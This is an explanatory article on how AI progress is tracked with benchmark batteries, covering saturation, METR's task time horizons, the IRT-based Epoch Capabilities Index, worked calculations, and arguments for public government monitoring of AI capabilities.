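# Tracking AI progress with standard test batteries, and the problem of choosing the tests

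## What a test battery is and how it yields a trend line

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Several benchmarks or groups of tasks used together form a test battery. Because developers release new models every few months, researchers can also use a battery to track change. They run it on successive models, plot each score against the model's release date, and draw a line through the points. Claims about how fast AI is improving rest mostly on these trend lines. In 2026, the Indian Express reported that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study one such chart, made by the small Californian nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), for signs that the AI boom is slowing down or speeding up.

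### Tasks, scores and harnesses

A task can be a multiple-choice question in law, a paragraph to interpret, or a faulty program to repair. The scoring rule turns the model's output into a number, most often accuracy, which is the percentage of tasks the model gets right. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) treat a benchmark as one or more datasets plus the metrics for judging performance on them. They also warn against taking percentages at face value, because random guessing scores 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers, and a perfect model may never reach 100% if the answer key contains mistakes.

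Every score also depends on the harness, which is the software, tools and budget a model is given for a task. The harness determines the wording of the prompt, whether the model may run code, and how many attempts it gets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reports that details of prompting can move a single language model's accuracy on a single test from 30% to 80%. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ widely even when both are correct.

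A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that level, the researchers call this stagnation, since a better kind of model may yet pull ahead. To measure closeness, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is the usual size of a chance difference. If R is the result, their index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the scores converge.

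On this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which means that first and fifth place were less than about 0.6 standard errors apart. The count is less certain than it looks because the index measures only how close the top scores are, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated. The standard error also depends on a discretionary correction for test size, which treats 10,000 questions as 100. When Akhtar and colleagues used the raw number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same grade on the five-grade scale, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

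### Six steps and the decision at each

Making a trend line takes six steps, and different teams could reasonably make different choices at each one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the study behind METR's chart, takes all six.

Choosing the tasks means deciding which abilities to cover and at what difficulty. Kwa and colleagues chose 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine-learning research, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. These include 66 very short tasks, added so that the suite could measure models from before 2023. The resulting trend line describes work of this kind, and extending it to law or medicine needs a separate argument.

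The researchers then decide which models to include, what harness to run them in and how many attempts to give them at each task, and run the models. METR's team gave 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 about eight attempts at each task. Practice varies on the harness. Liang and colleagues used the same prompts for every model, which makes the comparison direct, but they concede that a model that does poorly under their conditions may do well under others. Tuning the harness to each model gives a score closer to what that model can do, but the score then also depends on the tuner's skill.

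Combining the scores means deciding how much each task counts. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) weighted the eight language tests in *SuperGLUE* equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting them differently. Kwa and colleagues, whose battery included families of closely related tasks, weighted each task by the inverse square root of its family's size, so that a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, not 16 times. They then converted each model's results into a time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

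Plotting a trend line requires choosing which models to include and what date to give each one. The line usually connects only record-setting results, so it can level off but never fall. Ott and colleagues draw it this way and show all other results as unconnected dots. METR's team dated each model by its developer's first announcement. Because OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3, its 2020 language model, the team tested the closest available substitute and plotted it at GPT-3's date.

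An analyst fitting a curve has to choose its shape and starting point. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which means assuming a constant doubling time. They estimated that doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Fitting only the 2024 models on the same tasks gave 143 days.

The last step is to extend the line and decide how far to trust it. Kwa and colleagues projected that the time horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The choice of starting point matters a lot in a projection this long. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which would have to double roughly six and a half times to reach 167 hours. That would take about three years and eight months if each doubling takes 207 days, or about two and a half years if each takes 143.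 By 2026 The Indian Express gave the doubling time as three to four months, which would bring the date closer still. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) make a similar projection in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but call it "naive" because it leaves out whatever drives the trend and might slow it.

### An invented example

The invented scores below show how much the first of these decisions can matter. Three models are released a year apart, and each is run on the same three tests.

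| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average of tests 1 and 2 | Average of tests 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 model | 80 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Year 2 model | 90 | 50 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Year 3 model | 92 | 85 | 60 | 88.5 | 72.5 |

A team whose battery consists of tests 1 and 2 sees the average score rise by 20 points and then by 18.5, and reports that progress is slowing. A team using tests 2 and 3 sees rises of 17.5 and then 42.5, and reports that progress is speeding up. Both teams measured the same models correctly. They disagree because models were already near the maximum score on test 1 by the second year, leaving little room for improvement, while test 3 was so hard that it showed almost no progress until the third. Averaging all three tests gives rises of 15 points and then 29, but this does not settle the dispute. Equal weighting is also a choice, and adding a fourth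 test similar to test 1 would shift the result back towards a slowdown.

Suppose the first team retires test 1 after the second year, because a score of 90 leaves little room for improvement, and replaces it with test 3. The team's published averages are then 50, 70 and 72.5. Progress appears to have nearly stopped in the third year, even though that is when the models improved most on the harder tests.

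### From GLUE to HELM

The tests in batteries for language models have changed repeatedly since 2018. Most language programs then did only one task, and Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another. They took nine tasks from existing datasets, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and ranked systems by their average score. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above an estimated 87.1 for people without special expertise.

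SuperGLUE followed that year. Its makers kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and picked six more from about 30 proposals, discarding those on which a baseline program already did well. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), researchers came to treat the benchmark as a general marker of progress in the field.

About a year after SuperGLUE was released, models had again matched human performance. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, concluded that such tests missed important parts of language understanding. They built MMLU to test 57 subjects that people have to study, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while they estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

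BIG-bench (2022) aimed for breadth, with over 200 tasks meant to measure the capabilities and limitations of language models. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes a subset called BIG-Bench Hard, which kept 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater.

Liang and colleagues built HELM because developers were testing their models on different things. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of its core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenarios in common. Liang's team raised the average to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions, and scored qualities such as calibration and bias as well as accuracy.

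### Fixed batteries, replacement tests and linking

When a test saturates, its makers or their rivals replace it with a harder one, as SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. Scores on the old and new tests are not on the same scale. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, on which the best models had passed 90%, with a harder task that tests similar skills. The team, mainly from Google DeepMind, revised every new task until two reference models, both Google's own, scored below 70% on it. On the finished test, the best general-purpose model of early 2025 scored 9.8% and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%, by a form of average that gives more weight to a model's weakest tasks. The drop from above 90% came from the new tasks and the new way of averaging, so a trend line that joined the old and new scores would falsely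 show a collapse in ability.

A fixed battery avoids this by keeping tasks and scoring the same for every model over the years, but it can't distinguish between models if its tasks are all too hard or too easy for them. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Two of OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models would probably both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. A fixed battery can therefore follow models over many years only if its tasks run from trivial to very hard, as METR's do, with lengths from one second to 30 hours.

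Linking is an attempt to keep a long record while the tests change, by putting scores from different tests on one scale using models or tasks that the tests share. If several models have run on both an old test and a new one, their paired results show how much harder the new test is, and a model that ran only on the new test can then be compared with older ones. Ho and colleagues applied this to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to keep enough overlap. The method assumes that a single number can express what a model can do. They grant that this is not literally true and defend it as the simplest thing to try.

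### Four views of what to measure

Researchers disagree about what a trend line should track. Ho and colleagues favour an index built from many tests, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses their method to maintain one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Kwa and colleagues prefer the time horizon, because people who have never seen the tests can understand hours of human work. Sceptics of both argue that no collection of tasks can represent general ability and that no general scale exists, so a score describes only performance on the tasks behind it. Others look at AI's effect on real work. In a METR trial recounted by The Indian Express, software developers using AI tools believed they were about 20% faster but were 19% slower, though METR later estimated a speedup of about 20%.

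## The case for combining many tests into one index

Supporters of a single index want a measure that keeps working after the individual tests in it have saturated. Epoch AI argues that models now improve so quickly that any one benchmark can distinguish them only briefly. According to its data, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME. GSM8K could measure almost none of the progress between these two models, and OTIS Mock AIME would have measured almost none of the progress before GPT-4, but an index that puts both tests on one scale can cover the whole period.

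Supporters also hope that such an index will show changes in the pace of progress soon after they happen and give the public a record that AI developers do not control.

### The argument for public monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic argue for a public record. They point out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but have no regular figures for AI. Officials mostly convened experts when a question came up, which was slow and left them unprepared for new products.

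Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which is gathering information to reduce uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to reveal changes. They think a government that had followed standard image recognition tests could have foreseen the commercial spread of facial recognition and checked the systems for bias before companies deployed them. Without monitoring, they predicted, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, and lawmakers would respond to each surprise with hurried and ill-informed laws. They also expected companies to fund their own measurement schemes, designed around commercial interests.

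This argument supports regular public measurement, but not necessarily a single number. Whittlestone and Clark wanted many measures, including the fairness of deployed systems, spending on AI by sector, and the computing power that different companies control. Some of their examples require separate measures. If AI tools for attacking computer systems improved much faster than tools for defending them, a government might want to fund defence, but an index that averaged the two would hide the difference. They also wanted governments to own the core of the measurement system, partly because projects at think tanks and companies can be short-lived. The ECI provides the regular public figure they asked for, but it comes from a private organisation, Epoch AI.

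*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a more urgent version of the argument. It says governments should know when to restrain AI development, which means recognising systems that could automate AI research or directly cause a catastrophe, before anyone builds them. Because benchmarks often miss important capabilities, it also calls for mandatory reporting by developers.

### The equation behind the index

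The ECI gives each model one number for its capability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where an Elo rating can describe either the strength of a player or the difficulty of a puzzle. The statistics come from item response theory (IRT), which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI relates the numbers to test scores with this equation:

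performance = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Performance is a model's expected score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

The remaining term, α, is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. The slope is shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, and steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can probably do most of the others.

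Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

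The last row comes from solving the equation for capability, which gives C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/α, where p is the expected score and ln is the natural logarithm. For a score of 80%, p/(1 − p) is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which requires a capability of D + (ln 4)/α. For a score of 20%, it is 1/4, whose logarithm is −ln 4, which requires a capability of D − (ln 4)/α. The difficulty D cancels when we subtract, so the distance between the two is 2(ln 4)/α, or about 2.77/α, and depends only on the slope α. This distance is 34.7 points for a slope of 0.08 and 13.2 points for a slope of 0.21.

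WeirdML is therefore most useful for models between about 128 and 163 on the ECI scale, and ARC-AGI for models between about 139 and 152. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar ability, but at the recent rate of about 14 points a year, the leading models would cross its range in less than a year, compared with two and a half years for WeirdML.

### Estimating capability, difficulty and slope together

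Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from a table of scores, because nobody can observe them directly. The estimates depend on models with scores on more than one test.

An invented example with two tests, each with a known slope of 0.1, shows how the overlap works. Model A scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. By the formula above, A's capability is 13.9 points above the old test's difficulty and 13.9 points below the new test's, so the new test is 27.7 points harder. Model B has taken only the new test and scored 50%, so B's capability equals the new test's difficulty and is 13.9 points above A's. The formula also gives B an expected score of 94% on the old test.

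Real scores contain noise and the slopes are unknown too, so no set of values will fit every score exactly. Epoch AI uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. The reported ECI score is the average of the model's range, and the 90% interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. The fit starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty and uses no information about a model's developer, release date or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). If Epoch AI had assumed that newer models are better, the upward trend would partly reflect that assumption.

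The fit also needs a rule for how much actual scores tend to differ from expected ones. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, a family of curves that covers only values between 0 and 1, the range of possible scores. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of the actual score is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where s is a noise level that the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. With s at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50% but only about 4 around an expected 95%. The distribution's parameters are μφ and (1 − μ)φ, where φ = (1 − 4s²)/(4s²). A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first raises any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers any score above 0.999 to 0.999.

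Scores near the top or bottom of a test's range are poor evidence of capability. On ARC-AGI's curve, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to about 2. A small scoring error near the top can therefore distort the capability estimate about ten times as much as the same error in the middle. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9 after all scores are put on a common scale. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

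The equation depends only on α(C − D), so Epoch AI must still choose the scale's zero point and unit. The expected scores would not change if every capability and difficulty rose by 100, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is one-twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because zero is arbitrary, it would be wrong to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two anchors have no margin of error because Epoch AI chose their values, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

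### Values and yearly rate in 2026

The table shows selected scores that Epoch AI calculated from data dated 1 September 2026, which covers models released up to mid-August.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
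| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in this data, but its interval overlaps almost completely with those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5, so the index gives little reason to rank one of them above the others. Comparisons across years are much firmer. For example, the top of GPT-4's interval is more than ten points below the bottom of o1's.

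Epoch AI estimated the yearly rate by fitting a straight line through the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, beginning with o1-mini in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for a line through ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If the reasoning-model trend continues, the line will reach 170 on 1 January 2027, and a record-setting model released then would have a 90% chance of scoring between 166 and 176.

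Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI value is an abstract number and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Readers can also interpret a value by looking at a familiar model's results. For example, GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150, scored 25% on FrontierMath when run at its medium setting.

The fit estimates everything together, so a model's score can change long after its release. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an earlier edition of the index, which Epoch AI based on 1,123 results from 147 models. In the September 2026 data, o3 scored 147. The difference must come from new results or changes in method, and it equals more than two months of progress at the current rate. Comparisons between ECI scores are therefore more reliable when both scores come from the same edition.

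### What Ho and colleagues found

In the research behind the index, which Epoch AI carried out with Google DeepMind, Ho and colleagues used the same equation with a simpler fitting method. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores. They also used a different scale, on which the everyday-reasoning test WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

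The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend for three years gave a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. To make this figure easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's time horizons and found that each additional unit of capability multiplied the time horizon by about 40. This converted the October 2028 forecast to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

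The conversion magnifies small differences. Raising the forecast score from 4.4 to 4.5, which also appears in the paper, would lengthen the time horizon by about 45%. The line has a mixed record so far. When Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise using only models from before September 2024, the forecast for the following year was slightly too low, probably because it did not account for reasoning models. They chose that date to make the test hard.

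The comparison with METR's data is also a check on the index, because the index did not use METR's tasks. The index's capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough models in common, the median was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, where a close fit can easily arise by chance. The index thus predicted performance on tasks it did not include better than a typical single benchmark did, which is some evidence that it measures more than skill at its own tests.

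Ho and colleagues also used the scores to estimate how quickly developers are reducing the computing power needed to train models. They assumed that capability follows C = k·ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from additional compute, and b represents the quality of the training methods. They estimated k by comparing models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share training methods and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

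This figure is much less certain than the trend in capability. Each Llama family contributed only four models, and because k appears in an exponent, small differences in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models imply a yearly factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. After also accounting for statistical uncertainty, the paper gives a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

To test the index as an early warning system, Ho and colleagues simulated models and benchmarks up to 2030, with the rate of progress doubling in 2027. With a moderate amount of noise in the data, their method detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, more than three-quarters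 of its alarms would still be false. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further. When they applied the method to real models, it found a speed-up in 2024 just below their threshold, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* later reported a near-doubling from April of that year.

The paper acknowledges that the scores leave out a model's speed and price, which affect how useful people find it. It also acknowledges that many benchmarks are unrealistic or contain errors, and that developers' products often run in a different harness from the one used in testing. A single number also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images on a map. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) responds to this kind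 of problem by estimating four abilities separately.

Another limit is that the index uses average scores on whole benchmarks, whereas classical IRT uses answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used averages because few benchmarks publish results for each question. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

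### How far the record is independent of developers

A public record is most valuable when outsiders can check developers' claims. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributes the gap to different test conditions and does not accuse Anthropic of misreporting. A trend line that mixed developers' results with Epoch AI's could therefore show a ten-point rise with no change in the model. For the benchmarks it runs itself, Epoch AI uses consistent settings and publishes most of the models' answers.

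The ECI also uses results that Epoch AI did not produce. Some come from the makers of the benchmarks and some, according to Epoch AI, from the companies that developed the models, so developers still have some influence on the record. Funding is another possible influence. Epoch AI is funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations, with some commissioned work, but Google DeepMind paid for the research by Ho and colleagues and supplied two of its five authors. Epoch AI describes the index as an independent product over which it holds full rights, and it has published the code, so anyone who suspects a bias towards Google's models can rerun the calculation.

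Models that the public cannot use are harder to track. For the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI reports results only for models it can access, which excludes those that companies keep for internal use. *The Closing Window* warns that a developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed. An index of released models would give no sign of such a model before its release, so public monitoring of unreleased models needs reporting rules as well as an index.

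### The objection that the list of tests is arbitrary

Critics can object that the ECI has no principled list of tests. The index combines the tests that researchers happened to build and run, not a sample drawn from a catalogue of mental abilities. Its rate of progress might be different if researchers had built other tests.

Epoch AI's account of its choices partly supports the objection. It started its own testing with GPQA Diamond and a set of hard mathematics problems because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and in frequent use. It is more selective about tests that others run, giving priority to those that are rigorous, widely cited and close to economically valuable work. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own selection, which overlaps heavily with Epoch AI's, probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

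In one check of how much the selection of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues dropped some at random, recalculated the yearly gain, and repeated this 100 times. The median was 0.54 units, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full list. 95% of results fell between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend evidently does not depend on one or two unusual tests.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train their models to do well on famous benchmarks. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which equals two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference may be due to chance. But with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect,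 and a developer may train for a test without publishing a score on it.

Users who distrust the selection of tests can choose their own, because the method works with any set of tests that have enough models in common. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

These answers address only the choice among existing tests, not the lack of tests that nobody has built. If the full list leans towards mathematics, every random subset will tend to lean the same way. A price index also depends on which goods it covers, but statisticians can survey what households buy and weight each item to match. AI researchers have no equivalent survey of how much each ability should count. In the ECI, an ability's weight depends largely on how many benchmarks cover it and how many models have taken them. The gain of 14 points a year is therefore good evidence of rapid improvement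 on the kinds of test that AI researchers build, but weaker evidence about work that those tests leave out.

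## The case for measuring ability in human working time

A score of 150 on the ECI means little to someone who does not know what GPT-5 can do. A percentage on a single benchmark has the same weakness, since 60% can be excellent on one test and poor on another. METR therefore measures models in a unit readers already know, the time a skilled person needs for the same work.

### Why hours instead of percentages

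Kwa and colleagues distrust percentage scores partly because of how benchmark makers choose their questions. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, removed questions that the best models of the time could answer. This makes models look weaker relative to people than they would on an ordinary sample of work. METR has a milder form of this problem. In a note on the limits of time horizons by one of the study's main authors, METR (2026) acknowledges that it mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two.

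Percentages also cannot compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and a leading model of 2025, because hardly any test suits both. Researchers who wanted to describe progress over many years had to judge how much harder each new test was than the last. Human time gives them a common measure. The language puzzles of the 2010s took people a few seconds, and the programming tasks that models now attempt take hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend in METR's results as a sign that human time measures something real. It also notes exceptions, including simple spatial reasoning problems and jobs that AI does quickly but that would take a person extremely long.

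David Rein, who co-wrote the study and had earlier worked on the science test GPQA, also argued for time over other measures of difficulty in an interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). He said that researchers usually call one model smarter than another if it can solve problems that fewer people can solve. By that standard, models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems are geniuses, yet they have struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted a measure that sets expertise aside and comes closer to the number of actions a task requires.

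Filan objected that METR's scale would treat multiplying 67 by 34 and solving a simple differential equation as equally hard. People who know how to do the multiplication need a couple of minutes, and people who know how to solve the equation may need about the same, but far fewer people can solve it. Rein agreed that time leaves out this kind of difficulty, which he thought other benchmarks already covered. He called his own account of what time captures speculative.

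### Choosing the tasks and timing people

The original suite combined three sets of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, called software atomic actions, which take 30 seconds or less. One of these is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes people three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

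METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it calls baseliners. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. METR's own employees did the very short tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they answered, because the usual set-up could add tens of seconds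 to the measured time.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because one very slow person affects it less and because it predicted the models' results better. Almost half of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. The researchers left these out because people often failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as boredom or never having used a particular tool. They estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. In RE-Bench, by contrast, every participant had eight hours, and their average score became the score that a model had to reach.

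### From success rates to a time horizon

A program scores every attempt, and METR turns the result into a pass or a fail. The next step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the length of the task:

probability of success = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function that the ECI also uses. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and, with base-2 logarithms, describes the effect of each doubling in task length. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

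The formula resembles the one behind the ECI, but Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of its tests from the models' scores, whereas METR fixes the difficulty of each task in advance from human time. METR can therefore calculate each model's horizon separately, and a new model's results do not change the horizons of older ones. However, the whole scale depends on human time being a good guide to how difficult tasks are for models. In the original study it was a fairly good guide, accounting for about four-fifths of the variation in models' average success rates.

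A time horizon refers only to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues then fit the trend line to the models' horizons, and they trust its slope more than any single point on it. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon will be too long, but the relative differences between models will change much less. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days at 50%.

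### A worked example

On the original suite, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope of the curve.

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 289/27, or 10.7, times as long as the 80% horizon, which is 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore 1.386/3.42, or about 0.405 per doubling, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task becomes twice as long.

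A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Multiplying 2.27 by 0.405 gives 0.92, and σ(0.92) is about 0.71, so the curve predicts success on about 71% of attempts. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
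| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

METR fits the whole curve to all the results at once, rather than working out the slope from two horizons. It gives less weight to tasks from large families and, until March 2026, applied a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow. The calculation above recovers the slope of METR's published curve but does not test whether the curve is right.

The 71% is also an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks can differ greatly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So knowing how long a task takes a person is not enough to tell whether a model can do it.

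### Horizons and doubling times up to January 2026

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite, now called Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. The announcement (METR, 2026) gave the following horizons.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
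| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

In the original study, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes. METR's figure for o3 has therefore varied even on the original suite.

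The doubling time depends on the starting year. On the original suite it was 196 days from 2019, 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. On Time Horizon 1.1 it was 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. METR did not run the pre-2023 models on the new suite, so it combined their old horizons with the new ones to calculate the doubling time from 2019, again about 196 days.

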